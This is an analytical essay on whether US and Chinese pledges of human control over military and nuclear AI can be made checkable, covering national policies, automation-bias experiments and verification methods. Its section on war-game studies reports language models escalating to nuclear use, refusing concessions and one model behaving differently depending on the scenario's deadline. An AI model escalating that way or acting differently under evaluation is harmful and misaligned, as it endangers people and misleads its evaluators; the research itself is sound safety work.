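These rules would treat some existing weapons differently. American and Chinese warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would be too slow. If people must be involved in "any" military decision, either someone must take part in every burst or switching the gun on must count as involvement. A rule covering only "major" actions would probably exempt the guns. Neither navy is likely to give them up, so the presidents can hardly have meant Bessent's broadest version.

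The US administration has also not explained whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or only approve the whole operation, a question raised by the Czech news site Volny. The difference would matter if, for example, a general approved three weeks of bombing and software then picked 4,000 targets. Bessent's last version suggests that approving the operation would be enough, because a campaign is launched only once.

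"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", since it could describe a lawyer who reviews a plan or a technician who starts the program. Bessent spoke of decisions "that SI makes", as though the machine decides and people take part, whereas the Lima wording left the decision to people. The Shenzhen wording therefore covers more kinds of force than the Lima wording but requires less of the humans. It adds almost nothing on nuclear weapons because, although any nuclear strike is a major operation, the Lima wording had already set a higher standard.

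Bessent said that both sides agreed, but China's published account doesn't confirm it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries a Xinhua report that Xi called on the two countries to guard together against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is one president's proposal about AI in general. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout also had both sides pledging greater cooperation on AI, but that pledge does not restrict the use of force.

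Trump gave yet another account of the conversation, saying that he and Xi had talked about AI and that both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Yet at the same APEC summit he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as VOA reported. The two remarks are consistent if he meant national rules in the first and international rules in the second. As reported, neither remark was about armed forces.

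This statement takes the weakest form of all, an oral summary by one side's treasury secretary with no written statement behind it. It still deserves some weight, because Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks and sat beside Trump as the Shenzhen meeting opened. He had an obvious interest in announcing a success, but he also has to keep negotiating with He Lifeng, and inventing a promise by Xi would hurt him. Most likely the presidents exchanged a general assurance about military AI. Beijing's silence is consistent with that, but also with Bessent having stretched Xi's usual sentence about human control to cover military AI.

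A Chinese diplomat who thinks an American weapon has broken the understanding can quote a member of Trump's cabinet, but an American diplomat complaining about a Chinese weapon can quote only Xi's sentence, which doesn't mention weapons.

### Three things called human control

Bessent's words and the Chinese readout don't match partly because "human control" has three meanings.

Human control of nuclear launch means that a person decides whether to fire a nuclear weapon. It concerns a small number of leaders, officers and command systems in the nine nuclear-armed states.

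Human control of military force means that people decide whom and what their forces attack. It involves thousands of commanders and a wide range of equipment, from drones to software that proposes targets.

Control of advanced AI means that people can steer and stop the systems themselves, including civilian ones. Companies and their regulators are responsible for much of that work.

A government can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. It might let only the president order a launch while its drones choose their own targets. It might forbid machines from making either decision, and a company in its country might still have an AI agent that breaks into a foreign hospital's computers.

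Officials switch between meanings of human control without saying so. On 10 November Bessent spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" in a sentence about testing models before release, ChinaTechNews reported. He was talking about advanced AI itself, but ten days later, on CNBC, he was talking about military force. Xi said at the White House in September that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to ensure that the development of AI stays under human control, Khaleej Times reported, and he returned to advanced AI in Shenzhen. Treating all these statements as if they were about the same thing would give the false impression that the two governments have agreed on the same point several times.

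Different meanings of human control can conflict. Trump's June 2026 directive on AI in national security requires systems to be steerable and controllable, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government. It also calls for a guarantee that no vendor can disable, degrade or modify a fielded system without federal knowledge and approval. A general has good reason to want that guarantee, since a supplier able to shut down weapons remotely could do so in the middle of a battle. But if the model starts to misbehave, the developer may be best placed to shut it down.

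### The United States

In October 2024 the Biden administration also forbade government agencies to use AI in ways that would take the human out of the loop in the president's nuclear decisions. The ban was in a framework issued under NSM-25, Biden's memorandum on AI and national security. On 5 June 2026 Trump rescinded that memorandum and replaced it with the directive Carahsoft summarised, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called the change a decisive shift from prioritising cautious governance to prioritising speed of adoption.

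Rescinding the memorandum removed the ban's original basis, but it is little evidence that Trump wants a machine to launch missiles. Congress had also declared a policy, in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision, though it attached no penalty. The Senate's version of the next defence act would go further and forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

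For other weapons, the main text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Its central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" lets the level vary with the weapon and the situation, and the phrase does not require a person to approve each shot. When the Pentagon reissued the directive, an official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system. The directive sets requirements for design and testing, and requires the people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

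The directive also leaves out autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon. It would not cover a military AI agent that attacked a hospital's computers, or software that only recommends targets. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed how little people agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

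American policy is moving towards more autonomy for military AI. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, based on a Bloomberg report, describes a new edition of the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. A chapter on the future predicts a shift from systems in which a human starts the action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

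Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine and the reply can both be accurate, because the official was describing current systems and the chapter describes later ones. Like Bessent's "major", the word "critical" lets the Pentagon decide which decisions count.

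NSPM-11 then gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June to ask how he would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or restricted commanders' ability to exercise human judgement. The 90 days ended in early September, but no public report shows that the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 wording is still the best guide to the rule. Hegseth has meanwhile proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two weeks after Shenzhen, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials had begun setting dates for it.

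Some senators want to put the human role into law before it shrinks. The draft defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", as the directive does. It would also have the Pentagon design and use relevant systems so that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* quotes both phrases. Judgement and responsibility differ, because a commander can be held responsible for a strike that software chose without having exercised any judgement about it beforehand. NOTUS pointed out that the bill doesn't specify what human judgement would look like.

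### China

China's strongest statements on human control are about AI in general. In the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it called for AI to always remain under human control and for systems that people can review, supervise and trace. Xi still uses almost the same words. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that he called for a "symphony of global cooperation" when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai last July. The phrase does not commit China to any particular safeguard, and it suits a government that licenses AI services at home and wants a large part in writing rules abroad.

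China has also addressed weapons in a December 2021 position paper on military AI, which asked states to keep weapon systems under human control and to make sure that people can halt them at any time. The ability to halt a weapon is more concrete than anything Bessent described, but a machine could still pick the target and fire as long as someone was able to stop it.

The following year, at UN talks on autonomous weapons, China proposed banning "unacceptable" ones, which it defined by five features: the weapon is lethal, operates without any human control for its whole mission, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and changes its own behaviour through learning in ways people did not expect. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban covers almost no weapons, because no army wants one it can't switch off. China could therefore support the ban and still build highly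 autonomous weapons.

These papers are addressed to other governments. China has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can't tell what Chinese commanders must do before they use an autonomous weapon. American policy looks worse in this comparison partly because more of it is public. Reporters had seen the Pentagon's new doctrine, so they could compare it with the Pentagon's assurances.

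### Britain, France, Russia and India

Britain and France have made the widest nuclear pledge in force outside the United States. In a paper submitted with the United States to the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The wording is close to that of the American review and covers warning and transmission as well as the final order. The pledge is a political commitment, like the one made in Lima, because the conference did not make it an obligation. The British Ministry of Defence also promised in 2022 that people would keep political control of Britain's nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems.

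For other weapons, Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" whenever a system identifies, selects and attacks targets. The ministry explained in its 2022 policy that this could mean supervising the system in real time or setting its limits in advance. An officer could therefore comply by marking an area on a map and letting the weapon choose targets within it. The Cove, an Australian Army site, treats the American and British formulas as separate policies, so even close allies haven't settled on one phrase. France refuses to hand life-and-death decisions to fully autonomous weapons but allows partly autonomous ones that remain under a commander's authority.

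Russia has told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that people should keep control over the machine, but that each state should choose the form and method of that control. This would let each state set the standard by which its own control is judged. By the end of 2024, Russia had made no public pledge on AI and nuclear use comparable to those of the other four. It also inherited a semi-automatic system from the Soviet Union, usually known as Perimeter. By most accounts, if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost, the system was built to signal a small crew in a bunker, who could then launch a retaliatory strike.

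India's 2003 nuclear doctrine allows only the country's civilian political leaders, acting through the Nuclear Command Authority, to order nuclear retaliation. The doctrine predates the current concern about AI and doesn't mention it, but it specifies who must decide, which the Lima statement does not. India has also argued that a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would be premature.

| Government | Nuclear use | Other military force | Main gap |
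|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Human in the loop for informing and executing decisions (2022); Lima (2024) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (directive, 2023); Bessent's account of Shenzhen (2026) | Trump has revoked the memorandum behind the 2024 ban and ordered an update of the directive |
| China | Human control of the decision (Lima, 2024) | Human control and the ability to halt a weapon (position paper, 2021) | No published rules for its own commanders |
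| Britain | Same as the US formula (joint paper, 2022) | "Context-appropriate human involvement" (2022) | Limits set in advance may count as involvement |
| France | Same as the US formula (joint paper, 2022) | No fully autonomous lethal weapons | Partly autonomous weapons remain allowed |
| Russia | No comparable pledge up to the end of 2024 | Control in whatever form each state chooses | No common standard to fail |
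| India | Civilian leaders must authorise use (2003) | No binding treaty for now | The nuclear rule does not mention AI |

### What the vague phrase leaves undecided

Washington and Beijing can both accept "human control" because neither has to change anything. The phrase repeats Beijing's own initiative and leaves out its armed forces. Bessent's version sounds like a military promise, but the word "major" leaves room for the systems in the Pentagon's new doctrine. The two presidents similarly endorsed a relationship of "strategic stability" in Beijing in May. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that the two governments define that term differently.

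Agreeing on vague wording may be worthwhile, because once a leader has mentioned a subject, officials who want a detailed rule can raise it and have somewhere to start. The Lima statement was short but still specific enough to be useful.

But a vague text can also make a crisis worse. Suppose a drone from Country A sinks a patrol boat from Country B. An officer in A had approved the patrol and marked the area, and the software had picked the boat. Officials in A say a human launched the operation, while officials in B say a machine decided to kill their sailors. Both sides can quote Bessent accurately, and no agreed text settles the matter. B now accuses A of breaking its word as well as sinking the boat.

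Other questions are just as open. Nobody has said whether a cyberattack counts as a military operation, or whether a leader who programs a retaliatory strike in advance has kept control of it. The Lima statement does not address whether a president may rely on a machine alone for warning that missiles are on the way. That last question would be the easiest to settle in writing, since three nuclear powers have already accepted the word "informing", but China and Russia would have to accept it too.

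## Turning human control into a rule that can be checked

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A rival can't check most of these promises, because they don't specify what a person must do, see or know before the order goes out.

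A checkable rule would allow American and Chinese officials who distrust each other to look at the same evidence and agree on whether someone had broken the rule. To write one, the two governments would first have to choose the point in a decision where a person must act, which could be the order to fire or another step.

### Six steps to a strike

A military decision runs through roughly six steps, and the person in charge gives the order only at the fourth.

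| Step | What people do | How AI could shape the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Operate satellites, radars and listening posts | Software discards most signals before anyone sees them |
| Assessment | Judge what the signals mean | A program rates an attack as 95% likely |
| Options | Draft possible responses | A model leaves out the mildest response |
| Authorisation | Choose a response and give the order | A one-screen summary favours one choice |
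| Transmission | Encode the order and send it | Software sends it too soon, or to the wrong units |
| Execution | Carry out the order | A weapon picks its own aim points |

Jensen and colleagues point out that language models may shape the assessments and options that reach the people who make nuclear decisions, though they do not endorse letting models make those decisions. A leader can reject all the options presented but can't choose one that nobody drafted.

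AI has already changed the early steps in conventional war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the US military's Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets. Before 2026, twenty soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In the war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. A commander still approves the strike, but far fewer people look at the target before that approval.

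The human choice that matters most may also come long before the order. According to early press accounts, operators of Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to suggest targets, approved strikes within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those accounts were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, whoever set that level had more control over who died than the officer who approved any single strike. A rule about the fourth step alone would not cover the person who set the level.

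### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more and rated the warning highly reliable. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted that an American first strike would begin with only five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket exhaust.

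Petrov later said he had never been sure the warning was false. Much of the story rests on his own interviews, and his superiors might have dismissed the warning without him. But the case fits a wider pattern described by the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2022), which wrote that human judgement narrowly averted disaster in some of the Cold War's most dangerous warning malfunctions.

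Petrov worked at the second step, assessment, and had no authority to launch missiles. The Lima statement does not rule out using software for that step. If software had done this work, the leader could still have made a fully human decision, but based on a false report of five missiles.

The main argument for such a program is speed. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take 15 or less. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond. The time budget below uses his six minutes for the decision, and the other numbers are illustrative.

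| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch and computers report it | 2 |
| Officers compare sensors and assess the warning | 5 |
| Staff reach the leader and present the options | 4 |
| The leader decides | 6 |
| Staff transmit the order and crews launch | 5 |
| **Total** | **22** |

A government that wants to launch before the missiles land has eight minutes to spare if their flight takes 30 minutes, but is seven minutes short if it takes 15. It may be tempted to save time on assessment, since software can compare sensor data in seconds. This would give the leader more time to think, but about a conclusion that nobody had examined.

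The 22-minute limit applies only if the leader must launch before impact. A country whose submarines can survive an attack and retaliate later doesn't have to decide that quickly. A promise never to launch on warning alone would therefore do more for human control than most rules about software, but it would require a government to accept that the first missiles might land.

### How often people catch the machine's mistakes

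A person at the right step helps only if that person sometimes disagrees with the machine. Psychologists call undue trust in a machine's advice **automation bias**. Along with errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles, it contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three service members. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that an organisational habit of deferring to the automatic settings made the accidents more likely.

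Horowitz and Kahn measured how readily people follow such advice. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and showed them pictures of aircraft. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each plane belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

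People who knew a little about AI followed its advice most. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. These figures measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them, since some of the advice they followed was correct.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of a similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the plane against a guide, an estimated 8.3% of cadets followed the AI when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% of the civilians.

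The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. In about 44% of the cases where the AI contradicted a cadet, the AI was right and the cadet stuck to the wrong answer, compared with 45% for civilians. This opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, can also be deadly. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected the system's output.

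The cadets' result is encouraging, but three features of the experiment probably make people look more alert than they would be at work:

- Participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. In an operations room, the machine's answer may be the first thing an officer sees.
- The advice was often wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review, which found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate.
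- The machine always spoke up. The experiment could not measure what happens when it misses something and the person never looks.

The catch rate determines how much human approval reduces errors. Suppose a machine errs in 2% of cases and its operator catches one error in ten. In 10,000 decisions, the machine makes 200 errors. The operator catches 20 and approves the other 180, so 1.8% of the decisions are still wrong. If the operator caught errors as often as the West Point cadets did, only about 17 would get through.

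The operator can also make things worse. Suppose the same inattentive operator overrules the machine in just 1% of the 9,800 cases where it was right. That adds 98 errors, for a total of 278, compared with 200 for the machine alone. This count treats all errors as equal, but in missile warning some are worse than others. A country with a secure retaliatory force can recover from doubting a real attack for ten minutes, but it can't recall a missile it launched because sunlit clouds were mistaken for an attack.

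### When language models play the leader

The aircraft experiments tested people, but other studies have tested language models by giving them the role of a national leader or adviser in a crisis.

In an early example from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play invented countries in war games. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

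*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a longer and harsher test. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options, described only in words, that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

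At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full strategic war was much rarer, and only one model, Gemini, chose it deliberately. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Threats seldom worked. The opponent backed down only 25% of the time after a nuclear move.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. When the scenario set a final turn, it used them in every game and won 75% of its matches. An evaluator who had seen only the games without a deadline would have called it cautious.

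Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally the software replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and disclosed the accident only to that side. Twice, an accident raised GPT-5.2's chosen action to full strategic war. Of the six steps, control failed at transmission or execution, after the decision.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, gave up the interaction of a game to collect more data. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked eight American and Chinese models every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models could choose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

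The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Two of the five options were nuclear, so random choice would have produced a share of 40%, and the models showed some restraint by comparison. Seven of the eight were most likely to choose a nuclear option when advising North Korea. Extra sentences increased the nuclear share for three of the models. They said that the state's survival was at stake and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response.

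The most useful result for anyone writing a rule is that five runs of the same escalation question, with only the order of the options changed, all produced the same answer just 43% of the time.

These studies can reveal weaknesses before a ministry buys a system. An official should know if a deadline or an added sentence changes a model's advice, and a simulation is a cheap and safe way to find out. Payne argues that models could eventually help researchers explore how crises develop, provided someone first checks where the models' reasoning differs from people's.

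These simulations can't show how likely a real command is to start a nuclear war. Payne's countries were fictional, his rules rewarded winning, and his deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Jensen and colleagues made their models choose from a fixed list, a setup they say was not meant to reproduce how anyone should use them. The simulations also left out staff officers who might argue with the models and leaders who might fear for their families. The programs that might sort radar data in a warning centre are a different kind of AI from a chatbot and could fail in different ways.

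None of these experiments put an officer and a language model together in a nuclear crisis. The aircraft studies suggest how often people accept bad advice about a picture they can check in seconds, but a model's argument for making a nuclear threat may run to two pages, with no guide to check it against.

### Four ways to write the rule

Drafters have four main approaches, and a government can comply with the wording of each while giving its people very little control. The clauses below are illustrations.

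| Approach | Sample clause | How to comply without much control |
|---|---|---|
| Ban certain functions | No AI system may transmit a nuclear launch order | AI prepares everything and a clerk presses "send" |
| Require several approvals | Two officers must approve any attack on a command network | Both read the same machine summary |
| Set a minimum review time | An officer must have ten minutes to review a proposed target | The officer gets 40 targets in the same ten minutes |
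| Set testing and training standards | Operators must first catch planted errors in a drill | The examiners plant easy errors |

A ban is the clearest of these if it names an action. Lawyers would have less to argue about if the clause said a machine "transmitted" than if it said a machine "decided" on a strike. Bans suit rare and terrible acts, but they may look like a poor bargain because no government wants to automate those acts anyway. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) noted that, before the Lima meeting, Beijing might have felt Washington was coaxing it into a promise the United States had already made.

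Adding approvals helps less than it seems to. In the earlier calculation, a second officer who also catches one error in ten reduces the errors that get through from 180 to 162. The second officer is far more useful when working from the original data, without seeing the machine's answer or the first officer's. A good clause would therefore regulate what the second officer sees, because two signatures under the same machine summary are weak evidence that anyone checked the machine's answer.

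A minimum decision time works for a planned strike on a bridge, because the bridge will still be there in ten minutes. It fails when a threat leaves too little time to wait. Any such rule would need an exception for the automatic guns on warships, and a government that wanted to evade it would describe more of its weapons as defensive. In missile warning, giving the leader a fixed ten minutes would use up two-thirds of the flight time of a missile launched from a nearby submarine.

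Standards for testing and training have the widest formal support. Kahn and colleagues report that by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a US-led political declaration that asks states to train personnel to reduce automation bias. A 2025 draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" this bias. Neither provision sets a passing score.

Examiners could score operators by slipping false alarms and wrong targets into a drill, then counting how many the operators catch and how often they reject sound advice. The West Point study suggests that some groups would do much better than others, but it doesn't establish why. Kahn and colleagues think training probably helped the cadets but say they can't prove it, and background knowledge of AI did not by itself predict who would make fewer mistakes. A standard should therefore measure what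 operators catch rather than their classroom hours, which may not predict performance.

For nuclear weapons, the best clause would probably ban AI from transmitting a launch order and require a named officer to assess every warning independently of the software's output. The ban covers the last steps before a launch, while the requirement covers the earlier assessment of warnings, which was Petrov's job. Conventional strikes are too numerous and varied for such a clause, and drills with planted errors look more promising for them.

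### An American and a Chinese proposal

Shortly before the Washington summit of September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* offered both governments something more specific than "human control". Melanie Sisson of Brookings gave an American view, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University gave a Chinese one. Both have taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

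Sisson proposed that only people should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or strategically important infrastructure. She feared that the victim might mistake an accidental attack for a deliberate one, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

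Jiang wanted explicit red lines barring AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wanted the two countries to protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. He called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise each country could use the phrase to justify a different degree of autonomy, and he proposed a military hotline for AI incidents.

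The proposals overlap on one rule that is narrow enough to draft: no AI system should attack the other side's nuclear command network by itself. This rule would go beyond the Lima statement, which doesn't mention cyberattacks. It would also be in both countries' interests, because a government that loses contact with its missiles in a crisis may suspect that a first strike has begun.

As reported, though, both proposals cover only AI that acts alone. Sisson's rule would still permit an attack on a command network if a person started it. Jiang's word "independently" would still allow a machine to rate the warning, draft the options and recommend the launch, as long as a leader agrees. Neither proposal would require a person to assess warnings, as Petrov did.

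Jiang's shared definition may take longer to agree on than the red lines. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the teams in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue found they needed two parallel lists of terms, one by the American experts and one by the Chinese, so that each side could tell what the other meant. Negotiators could avoid part of that problem by listing forbidden actions, since they can do so without agreeing on what makes control "meaningful".

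Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when they appeared. According to The Straits Times, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute had written in February that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, despite agreeing on the Lima principle.

### Checking software that a rival keeps secret

Nuclear inspectors traditionally count large objects such as missile silos, which take months to build and stay in place, so satellites can find them and people can visit them. Software is much harder to inspect because anyone with access can copy it in minutes, and two versions that behave differently look the same from outside. A single setting may determine whether a program recommends a strike or orders it, and the owner can change that setting as soon as the inspectors leave.

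Access to the code would be of limited use in checking human control. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that even its developers can't read as a set of rules. A government that opened its command software to a rival would also show the rival how to attack it. Any workable check must therefore show whether people are in control while revealing little else.

The easiest check is a declaration in which each government lists the functions it bars AI from performing, names the office responsible, and states at which steps an officer must confirm a warning. This would reveal few secrets. A declaration proves nothing by itself, but it gives the other side's intelligence agencies specific claims to check and makes any violation they later discover more embarrassing. China has published no rules for its own commanders' use of autonomous weapons, so even an unverified list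 from it would be new information.

China and the United States might find it awkward to prepare matching lists. The Straits Times reports that China's Foreign Ministry handles military AI in its arms control department, while Washington divides the work among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and others.

Governments could also exchange test methods while keeping their systems and results private. Bessent expected the new dialogue to include something similar for models before their release. Jensen and colleagues have already published their scenarios, prompts and answers, which could serve as a starting point. The Pentagon and the Chinese military could each run the same 151 scenarios privately on their own systems, then discuss which questions had exposed a fault. Both sides would have fewer dangerous systems without needing to trust each other. But neither could tell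 from a shared test whether the other had passed it or even used it, and developers can train a system to do well on questions they have seen.

A **demonstration** would show more. The host would run a warning exercise in front of foreign observers, feed in a false alarm and let them see whether the officers on duty challenged it. The experiments suggest that one successful run would mean little if the exercise used a language model, since the same question often produces different answers. They also suggest that the observers should insist that the exercise include a deadline, because GPT-5.2 behaved very differently with one. The observers should choose the false alarm and, if the host allows it, the crew.

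Even then, the host could show observers a careful crew and a special version of the software. A realistic exercise would also reveal how quickly the host reacts and what its sensors miss, which is what the other side's military planners most want to know. The first demonstrations are therefore more likely to use a mock-up than a real warning centre. A mock-up can show observers what the host means by human control, but not what happens in the real centre.

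**Checks on computing hardware** could reveal whether inspectors were shown a special version of the software. A security chip can calculate a fingerprint of the software loaded on a machine, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip can also sign the fingerprint so that others can detect a forgery. Inspectors who recorded the fingerprint at a demonstration could later compare it with that of a machine in service, without having to read the program.

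Both sides would have to trust the chip, however, and neither would readily install one made by the other. Inspectors could check only the machines they knew about, so a government could use an undeclared computer instead. Every legitimate update would change the fingerprint and require a new demonstration. Above all, a matching fingerprint proves only which program is running, not that the officer using it is exercising judgment. Such checks are better suited to limits on training the largest AI models, which takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, than to a small program on a single server in a command post.

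| Method | What a rival would learn | Main way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | What the government claims to do | Lie |
| Exchange of test methods | How the other side looks for faults | Never run the tests |
| Demonstration | How one crew and one system behaved that day | Prepare a special crew or version |
| Hardware check | Whether a declared machine runs the agreed software | Use another machine |

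For the last steps of a nuclear decision, the most convincing check might be an inspection of hardware rather than software. Engineers can build a launch circuit with a switch that only a human hand can close, and keep all computers off the surrounding wiring. An inspector could examine, test and seal the switch, and anyone bypassing it would have to physically alter the equipment. Governments would then have physical evidence to show a rival, though they would still hesitate to let one so close to a launch site.

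No such device exists for the warning step. A program that gives officers a conclusion about the radar data can use the same screens as one that only displays the data, so a rival would have to rely on a declaration that officers assess every alarm themselves, and on watching them do so in a drill that includes false alarms.

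## Choosing between bilateral, three-power and multilateral talks

At most nine governments would have to accept a ban on AI transmitting nuclear launch orders, and two of them could start without the others. A rule for drones that pick their own targets would need agreement from every government that builds or buys them, a much longer list. Officials therefore have to choose whom to invite for each rule. A bigger meeting can spread the rule to more countries, but people speak less freely there and usually settle for a weaker text.

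The US-China dialogue is the smallest possible forum and is useful for comparison with the others. Two delegations can share details in private. In September 2026 the two governments published nearly identical clauses, but these place no duty on anyone else.

| Forum | Who takes part | Room for confidences | What it produces | Do Washington and Beijing accept the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | High | Short clauses | Yes |
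| Three-power summit | Presidents of the US, China and Russia | High | A declaration that omits AI | Yes |
| Five nuclear powers | Those three, Britain and France | Fairly high | Joint statements, a glossary | Yes |
| Military AI summits | Dozens of governments, with companies and campaigners | Low | Voluntary principles | Neither endorsed the latest |
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Low | Non-binding resolutions | In 2025 the US opposed three texts on military AI and China opposed none |
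| UN weapons convention | 128 states | Low in formal sessions | Whatever no party blocks, possibly a treaty | Both let talks continue, but the US opposes binding rules |
| Unofficial dialogue | Experts and former officials | High | Proposals | Neither has to |

### Three presidents in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin held the first three-way summit of their countries' leaders on 19 November 2026. They talked for 81 minutes, according to a CNN account carried in Romanian by Antena 3's *„Prietenii” dictatori, potențialul AI și alte concluzii ale vizitei lui Trump*. Putin had first proposed the meeting to discuss the war in Ukraine without Ukrainians present. Trump cared more about nuclear arms control, because New START, which capped American and Russian deployed strategic weapons, had expired in February.

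All three governments published the resulting declaration. The main difference between their versions was the order of the names, as Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, points out. Global Times' *Full text* (2026) shows four points:

1. The three countries will work to reform the United Nations.
2. They plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum.
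3. The International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction, and the immunity of state officials is of "paramount importance".
4. A nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and the three will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

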